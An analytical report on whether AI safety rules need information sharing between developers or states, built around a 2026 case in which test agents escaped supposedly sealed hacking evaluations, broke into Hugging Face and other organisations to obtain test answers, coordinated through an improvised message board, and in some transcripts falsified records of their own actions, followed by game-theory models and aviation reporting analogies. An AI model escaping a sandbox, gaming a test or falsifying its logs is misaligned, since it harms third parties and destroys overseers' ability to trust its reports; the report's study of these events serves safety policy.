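# Whether AI Safety Rules Can Work Without Sharing Safety Information Between Developers or States

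## What the question asks and what counts as safety information

Companies and governments that compete to build artificial intelligence (AI) also face some of the same dangers from it. A very capable system might help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers on a large scale, or it might act outside its developer's control. Developers and states have begun to adopt rules against these dangers, some by agreement and some by law. A company that tells its rivals how its system failed may help them avoid the same failure, but it may also show them how advanced its work is. Anyone who designs such rules therefore has to decide how much the parties must tell each other, and whether the rules could work if they shared nothing.

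The problem came up in practice on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI (2026), the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test of their hacking ability. The models had found a previously unknown flaw in the software that the test machines used to install packages. They reached the internet through this flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to get the answers to the test. Two days later, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic began to search its own records for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April, in which Anthropic's Claude models had reached the internet and broken into the systems of real organisations. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed the break-in.

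This time the cause was a misconfiguration. Irregular, an outside firm that runs hacking tests for several developers, had provided an environment that both it and Anthropic believed was cut off from the internet, but it was still connected. Anthropic identified the incidents by 24 July, notified Irregular and the victims on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's own models had got out of the same environment and exploited a real website, according to a separate notice (OpenAI, 2026).

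Anthropic may have owed information to several parties that week. The victims had the clearest claim to it. OpenAI, like any other customer of Irregular, had a practical need to know, because its own tests might have been breaking into strangers' computers at that moment. A regulator might also have wanted to know, and so might the public. Each needed different information and could have used it differently.

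A *safety protocol* is a set of rules of conduct that developers or states adopt to limit AI risk, whether by agreement, by law or in parallel without a deal. AI researchers also use "protocol" for a technical procedure for supervising a model, and politicians use it loosely. In *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, for example, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent speaks of discussing "protocols" with China so that both sides can agree on what the leading dangers are. *Safety information* means facts about an AI system's dangerous abilities, failures, tests, safeguards or security that bear on whether it could cause serious harm. *Frontier developers*, the companies that build the most capable models of their time, hold most of this information.

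### Six kinds of safety information

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sorts what developers could report into three groups: development and deployment, risks and harms, and mitigations. It proposes that governments receive all three, while other developers and independent experts receive only the last two. Dividing the information further, into six kinds, makes it easier to see what a rival gains from each.

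Safety policies reveal less than other kinds of safety information. They set out which dangers a developer tests for, what it will do if it finds them and who in the company decides. California's 2025 law SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework and review it every year, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. A rival can learn from the framework how cautious the company intends to be, and perhaps when it would hold back a product, but almost nothing about how to build one. An analysis for the California State Assembly notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures, so readers may not learn much from them and may find it hard to compare companies.

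Test results show whether a model can, for example, find flaws in software or help with work on a pathogen. Much of their value to a rival is in showing that something is possible. When OpenAI explained the Hugging Face break-in, it also revealed that it had an internal prototype "even more capable" than its GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its models could find new ways into a live system without seeing the source code. This could convince a doubtful competitor that such a model was within reach.

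Safety information includes reports of incidents and near misses. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, and hindsight can change which events seem to qualify. On 27 June 2026, weeks before the disclosure, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that were using an improvised message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The alert would have been useful to other developers running similar agents. But sharing it would also have shown them how OpenAI arranges its tests and where its monitoring was weak, and they could have used the story to win over OpenAI's customers. As a partial remedy, Kolt and colleagues suggest that reports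 describe the dangerous behaviour but leave out the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data.

Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that someone can exploit, and competing models often share them. A common type is the *jailbreak*, a request worded so that a model ignores its safeguards. In April 2025 CERT/CC, a long-established American centre that coordinates the repair of software flaws, issued a notice about two jailbreaks that worked with almost identical wording on many services. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* lists eight services affected by the first, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the Chinese DeepSeek. The notice describes the jailbreaks in general terms and does not reproduce the prompts. A rival developer that reads it learns that its own product is probably vulnerable too, which benefits everyone. Publishing the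 full method would create an *information hazard*, a risk that arises from the spread of true information, because criminals could use the method before developers fixed the flaw.

Safeguard techniques make a model safer by filtering out dangerous requests, training the model to refuse them, or monitoring it in use. They are the hardest kind of safety information to classify. Alignment techniques, which get a model to do what its developers intend, count as both a capability and a protection against risk, so Kolt and colleagues leave open whether competitors should receive them. A developer that shares its best alignment method may be giving away part of its product. Knowing how a safeguard works also helps anyone who wants to defeat it.

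Facts about computing power and training runs belong on the list because the scale of a training run gives a government an early sign of what a model may be able to do, though they reveal little about harm directly. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used scale in this way, initially requiring reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. Competitors would probably value these facts most, since they show how much a company is investing, what data and training objectives it has chosen and roughly when to expect its next model. Kolt and colleagues would share them only with governments.

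### Who receives it

Published information is available to everyone, including competitors and criminals, and nobody can take it back. It also reaches people the publisher would not have thought to tell. OpenAI wrote its July notice to help defenders understand what had happened, and the notice led Anthropic to find three incidents of its own.

A regulator can demand information and keep it confidential. Under SB 53, developers send incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, and large developers also send it confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models in internal use, according to the statute text at Counsel Stack. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that the state may pass incident reports on to the legislature, the governor and the federal government.

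An auditor sees more than it publishes. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, to assess how the models had behaved in the Hugging Face case, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. A *trusted third party* is an outside body that receives sensitive information from several rivals and passes on only conclusions or anonymised data. Irregular did something close to this in July, only because it happened to work for both companies.

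A competitor can often make the best use of a warning, but it can also gain the most from any other information that comes with it. Kolt and colleagues propose that only developers that contribute information should receive any. OpenAI and Anthropic were later negotiating a narrower deal, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*. Each would test the other's commercial models and keep none of the other's data.

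Allied states face many of the same dangers but share fewer of their secrets. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests American companies' models. On 3 August 2026, it told OpenAI about 19 events in which models had gone beyond the limits of a test. Two involved an OpenAI model, and the other 17 involved another developer's.

A state that admits a weakness to a rival also reveals a possible target. Saying nothing is risky too, because an AI agent that strays into another country's infrastructure may look like an attack. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the text defines an incident, and whether the term covers a stolen model,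 an AI-assisted intrusion or a market crash.

### Sharing, reporting and response

People who argue about disclosure often conflate three activities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, tried to separate them in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026). The table follows that publication, with examples added.

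| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After a defined event, within a deadline | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Example | Irregular's planned paper on how to run hacking tests securely | A notice to California's Office of Emergency Services | The UK institute's halt to its tests, about an hour after it detected the stray activity |

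An *incident report* here is a formal notice to an authority that a defined harmful or dangerous event has occurred. The Frontier Model Forum argues that near misses should mostly be shared voluntarily instead. It reasons that broad reporting duties would make serious cases harder to find among minor ones, and that companies will tell each other less if doing so can trigger a duty to report. The second point is plausible, but the Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, and they have an obvious interest in narrow definitions.

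A narrow reporting duty may pass on little information, as California's law shows. The incidents it covers include loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. OpenAI's alert of 27 June involved no injury, so a similar case would not qualify on that ground. When an incident does qualify, the report needs only the date, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use, according to the text at Counsel Stack. An engineer at another company could do very little with that. A state can therefore run a working system of incident reports while developers learn nothing from each other's mistakes. Voluntary channels are meant to fill this gap. The Forum's members have had a sharing agreement since March 2025, and a group around the chip maker Nvidia announced plans in August 2026 for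 a Shared AI Findings Exchange, according to Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*.

### What "without sharing" can mean

In the mildest version, rivals exchange nothing directly, but regulators, auditors and testing firms may still hold facts about both sides and act on them. Irregular would still have warned OpenAI. OpenAI's public notice is a harder case because competitors can read it too, so it is in effect also a message to them.

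A stricter version also rules out trusted third parties. Each side can still rely on *outside monitoring*, which means watching a party without its help, for example by satellite, sensors or espionage. It can also see any damage that becomes public, though damage tends to show that something went wrong without showing why. The week before OpenAI's notice, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI explained where the agent came from.

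In the most extreme version, the parties have no evidence about each other. Each follows the rules because it trusts the others to do the same, or because the rules suit it anyway. A protocol might work under the first of these conditions and fail under the last, so whether rules can work "without sharing" may depend on which condition is meant.

### When a protocol is meaningful

The answer also depends on what "work" means. A working protocol changes behaviour, lets the parties tell whether everyone is following it, and improves after failures. Suppose developers and testing bodies had agreed in early 2026 never to run a hacking test on a machine with a live internet connection.

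The rule would have required at least the UK institute to stop giving agents internet access, which it had switched on deliberately so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The rule would not have changed Irregular's intentions, because the firm already meant its environment to be sealed.

To tell whether the rule was being kept, the parties would have needed *verification*, the gathering and judging of evidence on whether a party keeps a rule. Verification often starts with a *declaration*, a party's own statement of facts, which others may then check. Anthropic could have declared in good faith that its tests were offline, but the declaration would have been false from April at the latest. So even honest parties need checks, and comparing written policies alone would not have revealed the open connection.

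As for improvement, Anthropic concluded that checking every path to the internet before a test and watching the logs during it would have helped find the problem sooner. A revised rule could require both, but only if someone writing it learns about the failure and its cause. A law that simply banned online hacking tests might change what law-abiding companies do even if they never spoke to one another, but any mistakes its drafters made at the start would remain.

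## Why safety rules may depend on shared information

People who say that a safety protocol needs some exchange of information may be making any of three claims. The first, about assurance, is that a developer or state will not keep up burdensome precautions for long without evidence that its rivals are doing the same. The second, about learning, is that several developers can have the same flaw in their systems, and those that have not noticed it need to hear from one that has. The third, about warning, is that in an emergency somebody has to tell the others what is happening, in terms they understand, before they respond in the wrong way.

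Each claim has its own premises, so an objection to one may not apply to the others. Assurance matters only if precautions are burdensome, the burden is greater when a rival skips them, and nobody can find out by other means what the rival is doing. Learning requires that different systems share flaws and that a developer recognises such a flaw when it sees one. A warning helps only if the sender knows something that would change what the recipient does within hours or days, and the recipient believes it.

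### Evidence that a rival is careful

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets out the assurance argument for companies. Careful development takes time, because a company has to test its systems, study how people might misuse them and sometimes hold back a product. When the largest reward goes to whoever finishes first, a company that cuts this work gains on its rivals, who then have a reason to cut theirs. If they all do, they finish in roughly the same order as before, with more dangerous products. The argument assumes that finishing first brings a large advantage. Askell and colleagues admit that it may not, since latecomers can build on the leader's research and know more about the market when they enter it.

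A simple game shows the effect that evidence about a rival can have. Developers A and B each decide whether to be careful, without seeing the other's decision. The payoffs in the table are invented, with A's listed first in each pair.

| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A is careless | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B being careful. If A is careful, it gets 4 when B is careful and nothing otherwise, so it can expect 4*p*. If A is careless, it gets 3 when B is careful and 2 otherwise, so it can expect 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which equals 2 + *p*. A can expect to do at least as well by being careful only if 4*p* is at least 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be at least 2/3.

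Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both developers do best when both are careful, and each would be careful if it were sure the other would be. But if each thinks there is a 1/2 chance that the other will be careful, each expects a payoff of 2 from care and 2.5 from carelessness. Both then choose carelessness and get 2 each, although they could have had 4 each.

Now suppose B takes a test that every careful developer passes and a careless one passes 20% of the time. Of 100 developers like B, half of them careful, 60 would pass, made up of all 50 careful ones and 10 careless ones. If B passes, the chance that it is careful rises to 50 in 60, or 0.83, and A can expect 3.33 from being careful and 2.83 from being careless. A less accurate test would also work if it passed fewer than half of careless developers, because at half the chance would be only 2/3. But if A initially puts the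 chance that B is careful below about 0.29, a pass on the more accurate test will not persuade it.

A and B each need to see the other's result, because they face the same choice. A also needs to know that B has seen A's result, or A may still expect doubt to make B careless. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that companies worried about the same danger may fail to cooperate if neither knows the other is worried.

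Information about the dangers can also help by changing the payoffs. If both developers learn that shared carelessness is worth only 1 to them, the threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/2. It also falls to 1/2 if being careful alone yields 1 instead of 0, for example because customers reward a safe product. Askell and colleagues list five such factors: more trust that others will cooperate, larger gains from cooperating together, smaller losses from cooperating alone, smaller gains from exploiting a careful rival, and larger losses when everyone is careless.

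Evidence that B is careful stops helping if A has too much to gain from carelessness. If the payoff for being careless against a careful rival rises from 3 to 5, A can expect 2 + 3*p* from carelessness and 4*p* from care, where *p* is the probability that B is careful. Carelessness is then better for every possible *p*. Even if A is certain that B is careful, it gets 5 from carelessness and only 4 from care. This is the prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the arms race between states in this way. Each state's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone becomes less secure.

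Parties in this position need enforcement. A penalty of more than 2 for carelessness would make care the better choice whatever the rival did. If the enforcer catches only half of the offenders, the penalty has to be more than 4. Enforcement therefore also needs information, but that information can go to a regulator without reaching the rival.

It is hard to tell whether the leading developers are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered "I think so". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take the exchange to suggest that each firm would slow down if its rivals did, as in an assurance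 game. But an executive in a prisoner's dilemma would also want rivals to pause, and might well give the same answer.

Because development goes on for years, evidence also lets a party respond when a rival starts to cheat. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can either race at full speed or hold their capabilities to what safety research can handle. If full speed is 1 and safety research advances at speed *g*, a firm that races in secret for *L* months builds a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can see it. If *g* is one half, racing in secret for six months gives a lead equal to three months of full-speed work.

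In this model, how much transparency can do depends on how likely a disaster is. Suppose a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. In the simple case where the disaster rate is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, no amount of transparency sustains restraint if that rate is below (1 − *g*)(α − β). If it is above (1 − *g*)α, restraint can survive any delay in detection, because a firm that raced would lose more through the added risk than it gained from its lead, even if its rival never responded. Between these thresholds, restraint lasts only if rivals detect hidden progress soon enough. Mutual racing remains a possible outcome at every level of risk, so better information can make restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

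Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies similar reasoning to a pause between two states and finds that evidence has to arrive sooner as the pause goes on. In the worked example, a state that starts six months behind needs a year to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Because computing power keeps growing during the pause, a secret effort begun after two years would take less than six months. From month 18.9, the monitoring needed to deter such an effort costs more than the agreement is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could hold until month 31.8. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so the direction of the result matters more than the dates.

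Faster detection can even do harm, up to a point. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops cannot start again, and firms with moderate trust may be willing to stop immediately when detection is slow. If each can soon see whether the other has stopped, waiting to go second becomes attractive, and the immediate stop may not happen. According to Fudenberg and Koh, an immediate stop becomes possible again once detection is fast enough.

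Evidence that a rival is taking precautions can come from sources other than the rival. Outside monitoring can supply part of it, as satellites do for arms treaties, although a picture of a data centre does not show whether the staff ran a safety test. Published laws can also help. If a law requires a precaution and the penalty is credible, each developer can expect the others to comply without communicating with them, and everyone can read in the law what counts as careful.

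Some precautions are also worth taking alone. If A got 2 in the game for being careful alone, instead of 0, it would choose care whenever there was any chance that B was careful. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI put strict controls on its research systems and accepted slower research as a result. It did not make the controls conditional on what its competitors did.

Disclosures can also mislead. If careless developers learn to pass the test 80% of the time, a pass raises the chance that a developer is careful from 1/2 to only 0.56, which is too little to justify care in return. Kolt and colleagues expect some misreporting, both deliberate and accidental, and propose independent auditors and legal penalties to counter it. They also expect developers to hesitate to report unless their competitors do, so sharing has its own assurance problem. They suggest, as one remedy, that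 each developer pay a deposit on joining and get it back gradually as long as it takes part in good faith. Askell and colleagues suggest that rivals disclose information in small steps, so that nobody risks much at any stage. They do not call for full transparency, which they consider neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability in all cases.

### Learning from other developers' failures

Sharing safety information would help developers learn of flaws sooner even if they trusted each other completely. Suppose five developers have the same hidden flaw in their systems, and each has a 2% chance per month of noticing it. A developer working alone would take 50 months on average to find the flaw. If all five immediately share what they find, the chance that at least one notices it in a given month is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, and the average wait falls to about 10 months. The chance that a developer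 learns of the flaw within a year rises from 22% alone to 70% with sharing.

The calculation assumes that all five share the flaw and that their chances of noticing it are independent, but either assumption could be wrong. Developers train different models in different ways, so a flaw may affect only one of them, and news of it may be of little use to the rest. Developers may also be too similar in other respects. If all five bought the same tests from the same firm, they might all miss the flaw for the same reason, and in the extreme case the pool would also wait 50 months. OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on Irregular, which made their chances of noticing its open connection less independent but also made one discovery relevant to both.

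A pool's value also depends on what its members share. If the other four developers pass on only one in four of the failures they see, the average wait rises to about 25 months. Kolt and colleagues fear that a legal duty to disclose test results may lead some developers to test less rigorously. If this cut each developer's monthly chance to 1%, the pool would need about 20 months, which is still much less than 50. Even a large collection can miss the most important information. When Kolt and colleagues wrote in 2024, the AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports, but it covered only harm caused by systems already in use and left out near misses, which aviation reporting systems do collect.

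One rival can benefit from another's discovery of a failure without the two sharing information directly. In July 2026 OpenAI told JFrog about flaws in the JFrog package software it used, and helped check the repairs. JFrog's other customers could benefit from those repairs without any contact between AI developers. This works for ordinary software with a single supplier. But if models from several developers tend to cheat on tests, no common supplier can send out a repair, so the developers have to learn about the problem from each other, from an intermediary or from something one of them publishes.

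### Warnings in an emergency

There is less evidence that emergencies call for shared terms. Askell and colleagues come close to this claim when they note that misunderstandings could damage cooperation, particularly between countries with different languages and cultural frames of reference. They add that when an agreement is unclear, there may be no clear line between keeping it and breaking it. A warning could be unclear in the same way. If a developer announces that an agent has "escaped", one recipient may picture a program that opened a web page it shouldn't have, and another may picture a system that nobody can switch off. The warning would be more useful if the developer said which systems the agent had reached, whether anyone intended this, whether it was still going on and what would stop it.

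Rivals such as the United States and China can agree in advance on definitions for the incident channel between them without revealing anything about their models. Getting the recipient to believe a message is harder. A state whose AI agents had got into another country's power grid would probably call it an accident whether or not it was one. The recipient has more reason to believe a warning that contains a detail it can check against its own records.

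A victim that receives no warning can still fix the vulnerability, change its passwords and rebuild its machines before it knows who was responsible. But it cannot switch off the attacking system, and until it knows the source, it has to treat the event as a crime or a hostile act.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in shows how hard it can be to connect what two companies know, even when they are already in contact. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials. By then the company had closed the flaws and replaced the stolen credentials. It briefly described how the intruder got in, advised users to change their access tokens and informed law enforcement. It did not know which model had powered the agents, or whether it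 was a commercial model with its safeguards broken or one that anybody could download.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data were safe. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to strange activity by test agents inside its network, but at first nobody saw a connection. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files on 20 July and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Each company could check the other's account against its own records, and they soon concluded that they were probably looking at the same event.

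On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models were behind a breach of Hugging Face's systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that he saw no malicious intent. In OpenAI's statement, he said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". Delangue could be expected to favour openness because Hugging Face's business is sharing models and data, but in this case the two companies did need each other's records to work out what had happened.

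Suppose Hugging Face had used a confidential alert channel on 16 July to send every large developer the technical traces of the attack, such as server and account names. If Hugging Face had already found the name of the OpenAI server, OpenAI could have recognised it within hours and might have stopped the tests before 19 July, when agents took control of machines in its own network. But the same message might have told OpenAI's competitors whose agents were responsible before OpenAI had investigated. A trusted third party could have avoided this by comparing the traces privately.

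The channel might also have helped Hugging Face with its analysis. The company first tried to study the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. A developer that knew who was asking could have granted access, and OpenAI later did so by admitting Hugging Face to a programme for trusted defenders.

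An alert on 16 July could not have prevented the break-in, which was already over. Somebody would have had to act on what OpenAI had seen earlier. By 26 May, an internal team had noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, responders took the package software offline after finding that agents had gained administrator control of it, but hacking tests resumed two days later. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication at the time, so they could hardly have warned others about it, even under a legal duty to report. A routine note about the May observations might still have led Anthropic, whose own incidents went back to April, to search its records two months sooner.

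After the disclosure, Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers, executives and much of the AI industry wanted OpenAI to share what it had learned. In late August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gave an outside account, based on six days that two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of these agents had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the test was scored. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. So even an honest developer that shares its logs may pass on some false evidence.

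OpenAI controlled much of what the investigators could examine and publish. It limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the signs from May and the events of 19 July. Its own response was also out of scope, so the investigators could not judge why staff had missed the danger. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the text except the basic terms of the engagement, though METR says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps.

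METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It admits that the possibility of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls as it drafted and edited its report, though it stands by its findings. Voluntary access gave outsiders far more information than a press statement would have, but also a reason to stay on good terms with the company they were investigating.

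METR has since called for deeper investigations to establish whether particular training runs encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work, according to The Decoder. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests narrower ones to provide the basic facts sooner. Other developers would probably learn most from the findings about training, which a company has the strongest commercial reasons to withhold.

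## How airlines and nuclear power plants share accident reports

Airlines and nuclear operators have shared reports of their failures for decades. Airlines are more like AI developers because they compete for the same customers, while many nuclear utilities had regional monopolies. Both industries started sharing after accidents that an earlier warning might have prevented.

### Investigating crashes without assigning blame

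Countries have had common rules for investigating air crashes since 1951. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains these rules as Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. Under ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), an investigation's only purpose is to prevent accidents, and investigators do not assign blame or liability.

Suppose an Indian airline crashes a Brazilian-built jet in Kenya. Kenya must protect the wreckage and notify India, Brazil and ICAO as fast as it can, even without all the details. It then investigates through an authority independent of its aviation regulator. India and Brazil may each send a representative, and Brazil may bring advisers from the manufacturer, so the company whose design may be at fault can help with the investigation. The manufacturer knows the aircraft best and can start on a repair early, but it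 also has an interest in the findings, which is one reason the authority in charge has to be independent. IFALPA's chart *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026) gives 30 days for a preliminary report and 12 months for the final one, which is issued after the other states have commented on a draft.

Courts can still hear claims and prosecutions, but in proceedings separate from the investigation. Investigators may not release cockpit recordings, witness statements or their own analysis for other purposes unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to future investigations. ICAO reasons that people will stop talking openly to investigators if their words are used for anything else. The final report can still quote material relevant to the cause of the accident.

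The rules also cover near misses. A state must investigate a "serious incident", one in which an accident was highly probable, if the aircraft weighs more than 2,250 kg. ICAO notes that these incidents differ from accidents only in their result. California's AI law, by contrast, covers a loss of control over an AI model only if somebody dies or is hurt.

### Reports from pilots and data from airlines

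On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided crashing on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports* explains that the crash investigation revealed this lack of sharing and led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

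The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, started its safety reporting programme in 1975 and soon asked the space agency NASA to run it, because it expected people to report more if it never learned their names. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes the procedure. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the names. Otherwise NASA returns the strip of the form with the reporter's name as a receipt, keeps no copy and deletes anything else that could identify the people involved. NASA sends urgent warnings to the FAA and other interested parties, and publishes its findings.

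Reporters also get limited immunity. The FAA may not use their reports to punish them. If it learns of a violation in another way, it can still record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, accident or lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
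- The person reported it to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

This gives a pilot a selfish reason to report an honest mistake quickly, before knowing whether anyone else saw it.

Pilots can report only what they notice, but airlines also hold recordings of whole flights. In 2007 the FAA and the industry began pooling these recordings in the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS). MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, acts as the trusted third party. According to FAA (2020), the participants would not share sensitive data until they had agreed on how to protect it and remove identities. MITRE strips out details such as tail numbers and combines the recordings with radar tracks, weather data and written reports. An airline can then compare itself with the average of the others without seeing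 any one competitor's record. Nobody may use the data to punish a participant. By March 2020, 45 airlines had joined and the programme could draw on 31 million flight records, up from fewer than one million in 2007.

Confidentiality can make shared safety data less useful. An audit by DOT OIG (2021), the US transport department's watchdog, found that the airlines in ASIAS accounted for 99% of air carrier operations, but that the FAA did not give its own safety inspectors the national trends. The inspectors could have used these trends to decide what to look for.

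Pooled data can also contain warnings that nobody acts on. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026) told Congress that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had found 85 pilot reports of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport, filed between February 2020 and October 2024. Automated data also showed about 390 encounters a month within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. ASIAS staff had access to this data but did not actively monitor it. The Army did not take part in ASIAS.

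NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the absence of effective data sharing as a contributing factor. Most helicopter operators did not know that they were setting off collision alarms in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out. More sharing alone might not have prevented the collision, because the probable cause includes the FAA's failure to review available data and act on recommendations. After a near miss in 2013, controllers at the airport had proposed moving the helicopter route, without success.

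### How much safer sharing has made flying

The largest claims for pooling concern the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which the US government and the industry formed in 1997. American airlines had recently had 13 major fatal accidents in 30 months, with 841 deaths, and the team set out to cut the risk of fatal accidents by 80% in ten years. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, explained the team's method in AeroSafety World (2007). Experts reconstructed past accidents as chains of events, proposed measures that might have broken each chain, and scored the measures for effectiveness and feasibility. Another team then estimated how far each measure would have reduced the risk of every accident in the data set, giving more weight to severe accidents. In a simplified case with two equally severe crashes, a measure that would have made one 60% less likely and the other 20% less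 likely removes 40% of the risk.

Using this method, CAST's participants calculated that their measures had removed 73% of the risk by 2007. They did so by estimating the effect their own work would have had on past accidents. The method is a sensible way to choose between measures, but it cannot show how many crashes the measures prevented.

Fatal crashes became much rarer. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) counts deaths in full planeloads, so a crash that kills half the people on board counts as half. American airlines' accidents from 1987 to 2000 added up to 43.9 planeloads, or 3.1 a year. CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) gives 13.9 planeloads for the next period, or 0.6 a year, which is about 80% lower. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) reports a similar fall of 83% between 1998 and 2008, but credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities as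 well as CAST. These causes are hard to separate because no group of similar airlines stayed out of the program for comparison.

Flying was also getting safer long before CAST. Werfelman (2024) reports in *Steady Improvement* that the risk of dying on a scheduled passenger flight has roughly halved every ten years for five decades. Worldwide figures in AeroSafety World show that the risk fell from one death in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 750,000 in the following decade, and from one in 1.3 million in 1988–1997 to one in 2.7 million in CAST's first decade. It fell by slightly more than half both times. The worldwide trend is an imperfect test of CAST's work because its members flew mainly in the United States, but it suggests that much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

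The starting date is another problem, because CAST began after an unusually bad run that was unlikely to last. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data* lists 1 death on US airlines in 1993, 380 in 1996, 8 in 1997 and 531 in 2001, the year of the September 11 attacks. When deaths vary this much from year to year, the choice of years can make almost any policy look good or bad.

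The evidence is better for single hazards. Airliners carry a system that warns pilots when they fly too close to the ground. Through voluntary reports, ASIAS analysts learned that the alarm sometimes sounded without apparent danger and that pilots were becoming less responsive to it. The analysts worked out what triggered the false alarms, CAST adopted two remedies, and reports of false alarms fell, according to the FAA. The link between sharing and the result is much more direct here, though the result concerns false alarms, not deaths.

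### The warning from Davis-Besse

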